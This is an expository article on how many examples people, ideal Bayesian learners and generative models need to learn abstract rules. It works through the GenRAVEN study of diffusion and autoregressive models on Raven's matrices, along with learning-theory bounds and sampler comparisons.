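# How many examples people and generative models need to learn abstract rules

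## Abstract rules, examples and the claim that people need fewer

A Raven's matrix is a puzzle made of a three-by-three grid of panels, with the last panel left blank for the solver to fill in. In one example, the first row shows two circles, then five circles, then three. The second row shows four triangles, one triangle and six triangles, and the third shows three squares, one square and the blank panel. Number, size and colour vary without any pattern, but the shape stays the same along each row. The last panel should therefore contain squares, in any number, size and colour.

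The rule here is "constant shape". "Constant" is the relation, the pattern that runs along the row, and "shape" is the attribute, the property that follows the pattern. Changing either part or both gives a different rule, such as "constant" applied to size, or "increases by one" applied to number, where a row might hold three, four and then five objects. An abstract rule, in this sense, is a relation applied to an attribute, whatever the particular objects. Anyone who has grasped "constant shape" can use it on a row of hexagons without having seen a hexagon in an earlier row.

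People can often pick up such a rule from the two finished rows alone. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, trained neural networks from scratch on matrices of this kind and found that the networks needed thousands of examples of each rule. The size of this difference depends on what counts as an example and on what each learner already knew.

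John C. Raven made the first of these tests in the 1930s, while working with the geneticist Lionel Penrose on the inherited and environmental causes of intellectual disability. In *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Yang and Kunda (2023) explain that the items had to be wordless and nearly self-explanatory because Raven had to test whole families at home, at school and in noisy workplaces, and some of the people could not read. He based the tests on the theory of general intelligence developed by the psychologist Charles Spearman, with whom he had studied. Spearman's theory included an "eductive" ability to find the scheme in a confusing display, which most writers now call inductive reasoning.

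In the classical test, the solver picks the missing panel from a set of up to eight answers. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) lists the hidden rules, which include constancy, progression and logical operations such as AND and XOR (XOR keeps whatever appears in exactly one of the first two panels). In the generative version, the solver has to produce the panel without an answer set. This removes the one-in-eight chance of a lucky guess and suits generative models.

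### Why examples alone never settle a rule

Two finished rows do not strictly establish "constant shape", though they look like plenty of evidence for it. The rule "every row keeps its shape, except that a row beginning with squares ends in circles" also fits both rows but gives a different answer for the third, even though nobody would propose it.

This is an old point in philosophy, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove it by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose an unknown function maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and a learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could map to any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, agree with the data. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them map 0 to 0, exactly 19¹⁵ map 0 to 1, and so on up to 18. A learner who began by treating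 all functions as equally likely therefore knows no more about the value at 0 than before the three observations. Further observations rule out more functions, but those that remain are still evenly split on every unseen input.

Most people answer 0 anyway, because f(x) = x is the obvious guess. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that returns to 0 after 18, matches the same three observations but gives 9. One argument for f(x) = x is that it comes from a small family, the 361 straight lines, while there are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and a family that large can fit almost any three points by chance. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the cubic also belongs to a family of just 361, the cubics that share its first two terms. That family looks contrived only to someone who already prefers straight lines.

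Such a preference is an inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). The term is not a criticism, since a learner needs some bias to generalise at all.

A learner could pick up part of its bias from experience, but the counting argument also applies there, because working out which preferences lead to correct answers is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in a huge population computes one fixed function, and it survives a day only if it answers that day's input correctly. After three days on inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has answered all three correctly. On day four the survivors do no better than chance, unless some functions were more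 common than others in the starting population.

This result has limits that matter for matrices. It gives equal weight to every conceivable function, which no real learner does. It also doesn't show which bias is good, or how many examples a learner with a particular bias will need. A solver who already knows that the answer is one of a few dozen simple relations on a few attributes may need very little data. In practice, the useful questions are about a learner's prior knowledge and biases. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that, in their task, a finite set of matrices leaves the rule under-specified, so what a person or machine learns from them will reflect its inductive bias.

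Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. Both the level and the task must be stated, since a learner may need far fewer examples to complete a matrix correctly nine times in ten than to draw whole matrices that reliably obey the rule. Pre-training is training on other data before the task's own examples, and it is one way to give a learner a better inductive bias. An adult taking a Raven's test has had decades of something similar, through experience with shapes, counting and puzzles, while a network that starts from random weights has had none.

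### Two kinds of model, and two ways to fill a gap

A generative model learns from examples to produce more items of the same kind. With matrices, its task can be unconditional generation, in which it produces all nine panels from scratch, or panel completion, in which it receives eight panels and produces the ninth. To isolate the rules, Wang and colleagues replaced the pictures with numbers. Each matrix becomes a grid of 81 positions, nine to a panel, and each position holds three whole numbers for the shape, size and colour of an object, or a code for "empty".

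Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, describes how a diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training round mixes a clean example with noise at a random level, as a × example + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1 and a larger b means more noise. The network receives the mixture and the noise level, and training adjusts its weights so that it estimates the added noise more accurately. After many rounds it can estimate the noise in anything resembling its training data. To generate a new example, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. Every position in the matrix can change until the last step, so the model can still adjust the first panel to fit the ninth. The model outputs decimals, which Wang and colleagues round to the nearest whole number.

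Panel completion is awkward for a model built this way, because it has learned to produce all nine panels together and has no built-in way to keep eight of them fixed. The simplest remedy is to overwrite the known panels at every step with copies of the true ones, noised to match that step, and let the model denoise the rest around them. Zheng, Lan and Wang (2025) note in *LanPaint* that this replacement method can be inaccurate, and in images it may leave a visible seam between the given part and the generated part. RePaint repeatedly adds noise back and removes it again, which gives the generated part more chances to adjust to the given part. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler, from *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023), runs many candidate completions in parallel and gives more weight to the promising ones. Its results approach the exact answer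 as the number of candidates grows. A diffusion model's score on panel completion therefore depends on both what the network has learned and how well the sampling method uses it.

An autoregressive model writes its output one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. This relies on an identity that holds for any probability distribution. For three pieces, the identity is p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂), where the bar means "given". During training, the network is shown the start of each example, and its weights are adjusted so that it assigns a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. GPT-type language models do this with fragments of words. Wang and colleagues turned the 81 positions in each matrix into a sequence, going through one panel at a time and taking the panels row by row. The model generates a matrix by sampling the first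 object, then the second given the first, and so on, and it cannot change an object it has already placed.

Guo and Ermon (2025), in *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding*, point out that an ordinary autoregressive model can continue from a beginning but has no direct way to use a prompt that sits anywhere else. Programmers who want to fill in missing code in the middle of a file often get round this by moving the gap to the end of the sequence, a practice that *DreamOn* (2026) describes. Raven's format does not need this workaround because the blank panel is the ninth, so the model reads 72 positions and writes the remaining nine, the same operation it practised in training. The puzzle's layout therefore favours autoregressive models, and a difference between the two families' completion scores is weak evidence about which has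 the better grasp of the rule.

### Copying the examples versus learning the rule

Both training methods are flawed because they reward a model for matching its training examples rather than for learning the rule that produced them. According to *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), a diffusion model minimises its training objective by memorising, so that its denoising always ends at one of the training examples. Models in use nevertheless produce new samples. The objective alone cannot explain this, so the cause must lie in the network or in the way training proceeds.

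A model that generates a matrix obeying "constant shape" has not necessarily learned the rule, because it may have copied the matrix. Researchers need to check both whether the sample obeys a rule and whether it already appears in the training set. With photographs the first check is almost impossible, since nobody can write down the rule for a valid photograph. For this reason, Binxu Wang, the first author of the 2024 study, and other colleagues use artificial data in *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026). Because the researchers wrote the rule, a program can run both checks on every sample. A model may also stitch copied panels or rows into a matrix that is new as a whole. Whether that counts as learning the rule depends on the rule. A copied row can already obey "constant shape", but a single copied panel can't, because the rule applies across a row.

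### ARC puzzles

The other relevant test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the software engineer François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver must work out how the inputs become the outputs, then draw the output for a new input. Puzzles typically have two to five example pairs, and their grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The solver gets two attempts at each test input (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The rules are more varied than those in Raven's matrices. In one puzzle described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), the solver must extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

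Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so a model cannot prepare by seeing thousands of instances of that rule. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles include only a few examples for this purpose, which leaves statistical pattern-matching little to work with. The designers were also unusually explicit about inductive bias. They meant the puzzles to require only a few things people know very early in life, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers, and what symmetry and connection look like. A network trained on matrix problems, by contrast, sees a great many instances of each rule on a fixed list and is then tested on one more instance. Performance on one test does not translate into performance on the other.

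### The 2024 claim about people

Wang and colleagues built their matrices from 40 rules and withheld five of them from training. In their discussion, they write that the models' "sample complexity and generalization still fall short of humans". For the models, the evidence comes from the smallest training set, which had 400 examples per rule. They report that both model families failed at panel completion and at generation with that set. The claim about generation fits poorly with their own finding that one autoregressive model, GPT-2, generated less consistent matrices as its training set grew. The next largest training set had 4,000 examples per rule, so learning could begin anywhere between those two sizes.

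The human side of the comparison is one sentence containing two claims. The first is that people "can learn these rules with fewer samples", but fewer than 400 could mean two examples or 200. The second is that they can do so without seeing all 40 rules, which requires applying what they have learned to rules they have not been shown. A person might manage that even after long training on the other rules.

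Both claims are plausible, but the paper reports no human test and the sentence cites no earlier experiment. The comparison also covers only networks trained solely on these matrices, not large pre-trained systems. A preview of one such system, OpenAI's o3, had scored 88% on the original ARC by the end of 2024, as Chollet and colleagues record. Wang and colleagues treat the human comparison as unfinished. They ask which inductive biases or what pre-training might close the gap, and suggest testing people on the same rules to see which family of models behaves more like them.

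## The fewest examples that could suffice

Knowing how many examples a perfect reasoner would need helps in judging whether 14,000 is a lot or two is impressively few. Researchers can calculate that number by modeling an ideal learner, which starts with a list of possible rules, gives each one a probability, and updates those probabilities correctly after every example. No person or machine that starts from the same list and probabilities can do better on average, so the result is a lower limit for both.

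### Two rows of matching shapes

The learner updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each rule's probability by the chance that the rule would have produced the new example, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With only two rules, this multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of those two chances.

Suppose there are seven shapes and every panel contains one of them. A row of three panels can then take 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 forms. The rule "anything goes" allows all 343, while "constant shape" allows only seven. A row of three circles fits both rules. If rows are drawn at random from those a rule allows, this row has probability 1/343 under "anything goes" and 1/7 under "constant shape", so seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of "constant shape" by 49. A second matching row multiplies them by 49 again, for a total factor of 2,401. A learner who began with the two rules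 equally likely is now more than 99.9% sure of "constant shape", and one who began at 1,000 to 1 against it now favours it by 2.4 to 1.

No row could ever contradict "anything goes", so a learner that dropped only contradicted rules would keep it forever. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi describe the same puzzle for children learning to talk in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013). A child who hears "he's taller than she is" might conclude that "is" can always be shortened. Adults never say "he is taller than she's", but nothing they do say contradicts the child's rule. The learner has to notice what is missing. If the shortened form were allowed everywhere, the child would have heard it in sentences like that one by now, and if any row were allowed, the chance of both rows matching would be 1 in 2,401.

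Psychologists call this preference for narrower rules the size principle. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested it on varied datasets and found broad support, so the principle seems to describe people to some extent, as well as ideal learners.

The principle depends on how the examples were chosen. The factor of 49 assumes that someone picked the rows from among those that obey the rule, as a puzzle-setter does. If someone instead picked rows without regard to the rule and then confirmed that each was allowed, both rules would predict the same confirmations, so the odds between them would stay the same however many rows the learner saw.

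The size principle can also favour rules that are too narrow. The rule "all circles or all triangles" allows only two rows. After one row of circles and one of triangles, the size principle favours it over "constant shape" by 3.5 × 3.5, or about 12 to 1. At the extreme, it favours the rule "exactly the examples seen so far", which is memorisation. The starting probabilities have to offset this preference. Seven shapes make 21 different pairs, so if a learner gives the pair rules as a group the same starting probability as "constant shape", each pair rule gets only 1/21 as much. "Constant shape" then remains more probable by 21 to 12.25, or 1.7 to 1. A third row that starts with two squares rules out the pair of circles and triangles.

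### What is left to learn once the list is known

If the learner knows the 40 rules that Wang and colleagues used, one complete row is usually enough to identify the rule, because their program redrew any other attribute that followed a rule by accident. A few ambiguities remain. If the seven shapes have codes from 0 to 6, the row 2, 4, 6 fits both "increases by two", which allows three rows, and "the third is the sum of the first two", which allows 28. The size principle favours the first rule by about 9 to 1, and a second row of 1, 3, 5 rules out the other.

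This learner needs no training matrices for panel completion, since it can infer the rule from the puzzle's two finished rows. Training could only teach it which of the 40 rules are in use, and it would need to know that to generate whole matrices in the right proportions.

That takes few examples too. If the matrices come at random from 35 training rules, the first always shows a new rule, but later ones increasingly repeat rules the learner has already met. Once it has met 34, it needs another 35 matrices on average to meet the last. The average total is 35 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/35), or about 145 matrices, and about 230 would give a 95% chance of having met every rule. The networks failed with 400 matrices for each of the 35 rules, 14,000 in total, which is nearly a hundred times the ideal learner's average.

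### A guarantee from learning theory

The calculations so far assume that examples come at random from the rule. Learning theory offers a guarantee without that assumption, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning*. Here an example is a row with a label, "obeys the rule" or "does not". The learner has a finite list of rules, H, one of which is correct, and it picks any rule that agrees with all the labels. It will probably have a good rule if the number of examples, m, satisfies

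m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules on the list, ε is the share of wrong answers the learner will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable risk of an unlucky batch of examples.

To prove this, call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a share ε of examples. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

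For 40 rules, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives (3.69 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 134 labelled examples.

This guarantee is loose, and far fewer than 134 examples might do. It holds for any mix of examples, so it has to cover wrong rules that differ from the right one on only 5% of the examples. Raven's rules differ much more often. If half of the labelled rows have a constant shape and the rest are random, the rule "shape increases by one" gives the wrong answer about half the time. If all the wrong rules failed that often, the same proof would need only ten examples, since 40 × (1/2)¹⁰ is about 0.04. The proof also adds up the risks from all the bad rules, which overcounts the batches of examples that would mislead the learner about more than one of them.

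The formula is more useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows with the list of rules. Doubling the list adds only 14 examples. Making it a thousand times longer, from 40 rules to 40,000, raises the total from 134 to 272.

### When the learner has no list

A learner without the list has to consider far more rules. Description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule in some fixed language, is one way to measure how many. Picking one rule from a known list of 40 takes log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. A 1,000-bit computer program, about 125 characters of text, is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that length.

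*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a version of the guarantee in which each rule has a weight, and the logarithm of one over that weight replaces ln|H|. A learner can then allow every rule it can express and still learn from modest data, as long as it prefers some rules to others in advance. Wilson argues that large neural networks generalise for this reason, through a soft preference for solutions that compress well.

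In Hsu and colleagues' version of this trade-off, a learner should adopt a rule once it saves more bits in describing the data than it takes to state. Describing a row of shapes takes log₂ 343, or 8.4 bits, without a rule and log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, under "constant shape". The rule therefore saves 5.6 bits per row, which is the base-2 logarithm of the factor of 49.

The table shows both calculations for rules of increasing description length. The guarantee uses 0.05 for ε and δ, as before. The last column assumes starting odds against "constant shape" of 2 to the power of its description length.

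| Bits to state the rule | Labelled examples that guarantee success | Rows until "constant shape" leads "anything goes" by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 (one of 40) | 134 | 2 |
| 20 | 338 | 5 |
| 100 | 1,447 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 13,923 | 179 |

The number 13,923 is close to the 14,000 matrices with which the networks failed, but only by coincidence. The guarantee applies to labelled examples of a single rule, while the networks were given unlabelled matrices from 35 rules.

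The last column is the fairer comparison, and it is unfavorable to the networks. Even if a rule takes 1,000 bits to state, an ideal learner needs only 179 rows, or 60 matrices, to learn it. The networks had 400 matrices per rule. For "constant shape", these contain 1,200 rows, and using the rule to encode them would save about 6,700 bits. An ideal learner would therefore have missed the rule only if stating it took more than 6,700 bits in that learner's language. Either the networks' initial biases give a very simple rule an extremely long description, or their training fails to use much of the evidence. The calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

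The phrase "in that learner's language" matters because no rule is simple in itself. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out, a different language could describe a complicated rule in three bits and a plain one in 100,000. The guarantee holds for any language, provided the learner fixes it before seeing the data. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), a short critical note, argues that simplicity is irrelevant. Short descriptions help because there are so few of them, and any small set of complicated rules would do just as well if the learner committed to it in advance. On this view, choosing among 40 bizarre rules would take no more examples than choosing among Raven's 40, as long as the right rule was on the list.

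### Why not list everything?

One could try to avoid the problem by listing every rule a computer could follow and giving longer rules less weight. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed such a scheme in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026) explains its appeal and its flaw in *Solomonoff Induction*.

A learner can predict by averaging the predictions of all the rules on its list, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Its loss at each outcome is its surprise, measured in bits. Its total loss exceeds that of any rule on the list by at most log₂(1/w), where w is the rule's starting weight, no matter how long the sequence is. With 40 equally weighted rules, not knowing which one is right adds at most about 5.3 bits in total. If the right rule has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it adds at most 1,000 bits.

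The flaw is that nobody can run the complete version. The argument for this, simplified from one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that for any predictor a computer can run, there is a program that always outputs whichever next bit the predictor considers no more likely than the other. The program's output is a computable pattern that the predictor never learns to predict. Any learner that a computer can run must therefore miss some patterns.

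Limited versions have a different problem, which is computing time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that learning a program of up to 1,000 bits takes a manageable number of examples but, by exhaustive search, at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) estimates that about six positive examples are enough to learn any rule of language, simple or complex. That estimate similarly leaves out how the learner finds the rule, because it covers only the evidence needed to accept one.

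Designers can supply much of the list by hand, as Case and Danger (2026) did for ARC puzzles in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system has no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's example pairs, using built-in pattern-matchers for the basic concepts that the puzzles draw on. Without training on thousands of puzzles, it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second edition, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. The built-in concepts let it learn some rules from a handful of examples, but it failed on most puzzles, either because the right concept was missing or because the search didn't reach the right program.

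### The list as a shared cost

A learner that faces many related rules has to learn the list of candidate rules only once. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2019) works out how the examples needed then divide between learning the list and learning each rule. Suppose, for example, that a network already knew which settings of its weights amount to recognising some face or other. One photograph of a person would then rule out nearly everyone else, and a few more, with different expressions and haircuts, would be enough for the network to learn to recognise that person. A network with the usual vague starting preferences would typically need thousands of examples.

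In Baxter's model, a learner faces *n* tasks. Each task has *a* unknown quantities of its own, and all the tasks share another *b*. After *m* examples of each task, the learner's average prediction error is roughly (*a* + *b*/*n*) / 2*m*. The error would be (*a* + *b*) / 2*m* if it learned each task separately, and *a* / 2*m* if it already knew the shared quantities. The number of examples per task it needs to reach a given error is therefore proportional to *a* + *b*/*n*, *a* + *b* and *a* in these three cases, respectively.

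If the task-specific part a is 10, the shared part b is 10,000 (both invented figures), and there are 35 tasks, the number of examples needed per task is proportional to 10,010 for separate learning, 296 for learning all the tasks together, and 10 for a learner that already has the shared part. Even when the tasks are learned together, about 97% of the examples go toward learning the shared part. These formulas describe a perfect reasoner with plenty of data, and a real network might do much worse. The tasks also have to be related, and *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) warns that grouping too many together can do harm.

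A count in bits suggests that b is that much larger than a for Raven's matrices, though this is a matter of judgement. Once the list is known, choosing the right rule 35 times takes 35 × 5.3, or about 186 bits, the length of 23 characters of text. Nobody could write a program in 23 characters that defines panels, rows, five attributes and ten relations between them. So most of what a learner starting from nothing has to acquire is the list and the concepts needed to write it down.

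## Measuring a generative model: the GenRAVEN test

Wang and colleagues presented their GenRAVEN test at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. A program generates the training matrices, and a network trains on them from random weights without being given the list of rules or the concepts behind it. The network then generates its own matrices or panels, and a second program checks each one against the list.

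### Forty rules

Each rule applies one of ten relations to an attribute: shape, size, colour, number or position. One relation, "constant", keeps the value the same. Four are progressions, in which the value rises or falls by one or two from panel to panel. Two are arithmetic, with the third panel's value equal to the sum or difference of the first two. The other three, XOR, OR and AND, work on sets. If the first panel contains circles and triangles and the second contains triangles and squares, then under "shape XOR" the third may contain only circles and squares.

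Wang and colleagues count 40 rules, although ten relations and five attributes would make 50, and they don't explain the difference. The likely reason is that number and position count as one attribute, as they do in a sister dataset with the same ten relations, which Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) describe in *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning*. Each row in that dataset should follow only one rule, but a row whose objects keep their positions also keeps their number. Combining the two leaves four attributes, which give 40 rules.

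To make a row, the program picks an attribute and a relation, chooses values that fit the relation for the three panels, and fills in the other attributes at random. The first two panels of a row are never enough to determine the rule, so a network also has to use the finished rows. For example, two objects followed by three could lead to four if the number increases by one, or to five if the third panel is the sum of the first two.

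The program wrote 1.2 million rows for each rule and joined random trios into 400,000 matrices. Wang and colleagues then trained on samples of 400, 4,000, 40,000 or all 400,000 matrices per rule, with 4,000 as the usual size. With five rules left out, the four sizes come to 14,000, 140,000, 1.4 million and 14 million matrices. (They give the smallest total as 16,000, which counts all 40 rules.)

The three numbers for each of the 81 positions form a 3 × 9 × 9 block. Shape codes run from 0 to 6, sizes and colours from 0 to 9, and −1 for all three marks an empty position. Because there is no picture, a failure can't come from misreading one.

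The two families of models process the coding differently. A diffusion model treats the numbers as quantities, so a size of 4 lies between 3 and 5 before training begins. GPT-2 starts with an unrelated set of adjustable numbers for each code and has to learn the order of the codes from the examples.

### The models and the score

Wang and colleagues trained three kinds of diffusion model. EDM uses a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small neighbourhoods. DiT and SiT use a transformer, the design behind large language models, and differ mainly in how they define the path from noise to data. Wang and colleagues also trained two autoregressive models, GPT-2 and Mamba. GPT-2 is also a transformer, while Mamba reads a sequence by updating a running internal state. In a name such as SiT-S/1, S stands for small, and 1 is the side length, in positions, of the square that the network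 treats as one unit, which here is a single object. SiT-S, DiT-S and GPT2-S have the same depth, width and number of training steps, so comparing them is fairest. GPT2-M has twice the layers and twice the width.

For unconditional generation, the scoring program works out which of the 40 rules each row obeys. A row that obeys at least one is valid. A matrix passes the main criterion, C3, if the same rule holds in all three of its rows.

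In Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), *Do diffusion models generalize on abstract rules for reasoning?*, an earlier paper that covered only diffusion models, random attribute values gave a valid row 16.9% of the time but a C3 matrix only 0.03% of the time. DiT-S/1 produced 73.9% valid rows and 55.1% C3 matrices. If it had chosen each row's rule separately, with the 35 training rules equally likely, only about one matrix in 3,000 would have passed. The model had therefore learned what makes a row valid and also that the rows of a matrix should share a rule. It first learned to produce sensible codes for single objects, then pairs of panels that could begin a row, then complete rows, and finally rows that agree with one another.

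A model that produced only "constant shape" would score 100% on C3, so Wang and colleagues also count how often each rule appears.

The panel-completion test removes the ninth panel from 50 new matrices per rule and has the model fill it in. The completed matrix again has to pass C3. Random values succeed on 2.2% of puzzles with trained rules. A more demanding baseline is about 10%, because a model that copied the eighth panel into the ninth would solve every "constant" puzzle, and four of the 40 rules are "constant".

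Making the model produce the panel prevents a shortcut that undermined earlier work. RAVEN, a popular computer-generated set of matrices with eight answer choices, created its wrong answers by altering an attribute of the right one. Most of the choices therefore shared the right shape, most shared the right size, and so on, so a solver could find the answer by picking the most common value of each attribute, without looking at the puzzle. Odouard and Mitchell (2022) report in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that networks trained on the answer choices alone could exceed 90% accuracy. Shi, Li and Xue (2024), in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning*, favour generated answers for the same reason.

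A second weakness is that GenRAVEN's test puzzles come from the same program as its training matrices, so a good score may not carry over to other puzzles. Odouard and Mitchell wrote 210 new problems by hand in which something stays the same along a row. Two networks that had scored 73% and 89% on RAVEN's own test set scored 49% and 62% on these.

### Whole matrices and ninth panels

The two families ranked in opposite order on the two tasks. The table gives the scores for models trained on 4,000 matrices per rule. A dash marks a score that Wang and colleagues show only in a chart.

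| Model | Whole matrices that pass C3 | Completed matrices that pass C3 |
|---|---|---|
| SiT-S/1 (diffusion) | 70.9% | – |
| DiT-S/1 (diffusion) | 55.1% (earlier paper) | 45.2% with the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, 26.1% with RePaint |
| GPT2-M (autoregressive) | 34.6% | 62.4% |
| Random values | 0.03% | 2.2% (trained rules) |

GPT2-M was the best autoregressive model at generating whole matrices, but its success rate was only half that of a diffusion model with half as many layers and half the width. Enlarging the network improved EDM, GPT-2 and Mamba, but either had no effect on DiT and SiT or made them worse.

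GPT2-M scored highest on ninth panels, though the puzzle's layout favours autoregressive models. A diffusion model's score also depends heavily on the sampling method. DiT-S/1 gained 19 percentage points when it used a different sampler with the same weights.

### Why the sampler matters

RePaint pastes noisy copies of the eight known panels into the matrix at every denoising step. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), who introduced the method in *RePaint*, explain why pasting only once per step makes it hard to fit the generated part to the known part. The pasted panels don't depend on what the network has just generated. The network can begin to reconcile the two at the next step, but then new copies are pasted in, and the changes it can make get smaller with each step.

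In one of their examples, a model filled a gap in a photograph of a dog with fur that matched the coat but made no sense as part of the animal. RePaint's repeated noising and denoising helps, with the benefit levelling off after about ten rounds, but it does not fully solve the problem. Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that, in a simplified linear setting, RePaint remains biased even when the diffusion process has only two states.

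People judge a filled-in photograph by eye, so plausible fur may pass. A filled-in panel must follow the rule, so it fails if it shows triangles where the rule requires squares, even if the objects and their number look plausible.

At each step of the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, the network estimates the finished version of each candidate matrix in the group. The sampler compares the estimate's eight known panels with the real ones, adjusts the candidate to match them more closely, and gives it a weight that reflects how well it fits and corrects for the adjustment. It then resamples the group in proportion to the weights, copying good candidates and dropping poor ones.

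In the simulations in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, the squared error fell in inverse proportion to the number of candidates. Computation rises in direct proportion to that number, so using more candidates is slower. With only one candidate, the method reduces to a common heuristic that has no guarantee of accuracy. Wang and colleagues do not report how many candidates they used, so 45.2% may understate what DiT-S/1 had learned.

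The researchers were surprised that the diffusion models completed panels less reliably than they generated whole matrices, and they suspect the samplers are the cause. That explanation is reasonable up to a point. If a model could sample the ninth panel exactly from its learned distribution, given the first eight panels of a matrix it had generated, the result would be consistent as often as when it generates a whole matrix, which is 55.1% of the time for DiT-S/1.

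But the model did not generate the panels it is given in the completion test. A model generating freely can produce rules that are easy for it more often than hard ones, while the completion test has 50 puzzles for every rule. The scores of 45.2% and 26.1% also cover all 40 rules, including the five left out of training. For both reasons, a gap might remain even with a perfect sampler.

### More data helps one task and harms the other

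With 400 matrices per rule, all three kinds of diffusion model failed on both tasks, and GPT-2 failed on panel completion. With 4,000, the models worked. With more data still, the diffusion models improved on both tasks, and larger networks gained more from the extra data. GPT-2's accuracy on panel completion also rose, then levelled off.

GPT-2's whole matrices, however, became sharply less consistent with each increase in training data, and the small GPT2-S declined faster than GPT2-M. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. Copying could account for some of the decline. Every training matrix obeys one rule in all three rows, so a model that copies its training set passes C3 each time. They trained GPT-2 for a million updates on 64 matrices each, or 64 million matrices counting repeats. The model therefore saw each matrix about 4,600 times with the smallest training set, 460 times with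 4,000 matrices per rule, and fewer than five times with 400,000 per rule. A model that had seen each matrix thousands of times could well be copying. If so, GPT-2's best generation scores came from the data sizes at which it had learned least about the rules, and the later decline reflects less copying. Checking this would require measuring the share of copied matrices at every data size.

Because the training sets grow in tenfold steps, the threshold could be anywhere between 400 and 4,000 matrices per rule. Trials at 800, 1,600 and 3,200 would have narrowed that range to a factor of two.

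The number of examples needed may differ from rule to rule. The scaling results pool the training rules, so they would not show whether the models learned "constant shape" long before "shape XOR".

### The rules each family missed

The results for individual rules make that quite likely. Diffusion models rarely generated matrices that follow logical rules on sets, such as "shape XOR". In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang and colleagues connect this to a broader difficulty diffusion models have with rules that relate many values at once.

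GPT-2 produced logical rules more often than the diffusion models did, but progressions and arithmetic less often. The ordered number codes may partly explain this, since they help a diffusion model with rules about quantities but not with rules about sets.

GPT-2 did worst on rules about number and position, such as "three objects, then four, then five", or "objects only where both earlier panels have one". These rules depend on which positions are empty, and the way GPT-2 produces its output may cause errors there. For each position, the network divides its final output into three parts and decodes the shape, size and colour separately. If it also draws them separately, as this description suggests, the results can conflict over whether the position is empty. Suppose each draw has an even chance of coming out "empty". All three come out "empty" one time in eight and "occupied" one time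 in eight. In the other six cases the draws conflict, so the position might have a size but no shape.

Half-empty positions like these would scramble the object count but leave a rule like "constant shape" mostly intact, which is roughly the pattern of failures Wang and colleagues found. They do not discuss this possibility.

A per-rule score for panel completion is also rough, because it is based on only 50 puzzles. With one attempt at each, a model with a true success rate of 50% on a rule would usually score between 36% and 64%. Even so, the models tended to do better at completing puzzles for the rules they generated more often, with a correlation of 0.84 for DiT-S/1 and 0.59 for GPT2-M.

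### Checking for copies

Wang and colleagues checked whether the models' outputs were exact copies of the training data. None of the 800,000 matrices that DiT-S generated during training was a copy, nor was any single row. GPT2-M copied 4.1% of its matrices and 14.9% of its rows.

Copying explains only a little of GPT2-M's generation score at this data size. If all the copied matrices passed C3, as they should, about 32% of the new ones also passed, compared with 34.6% of all generated matrices.

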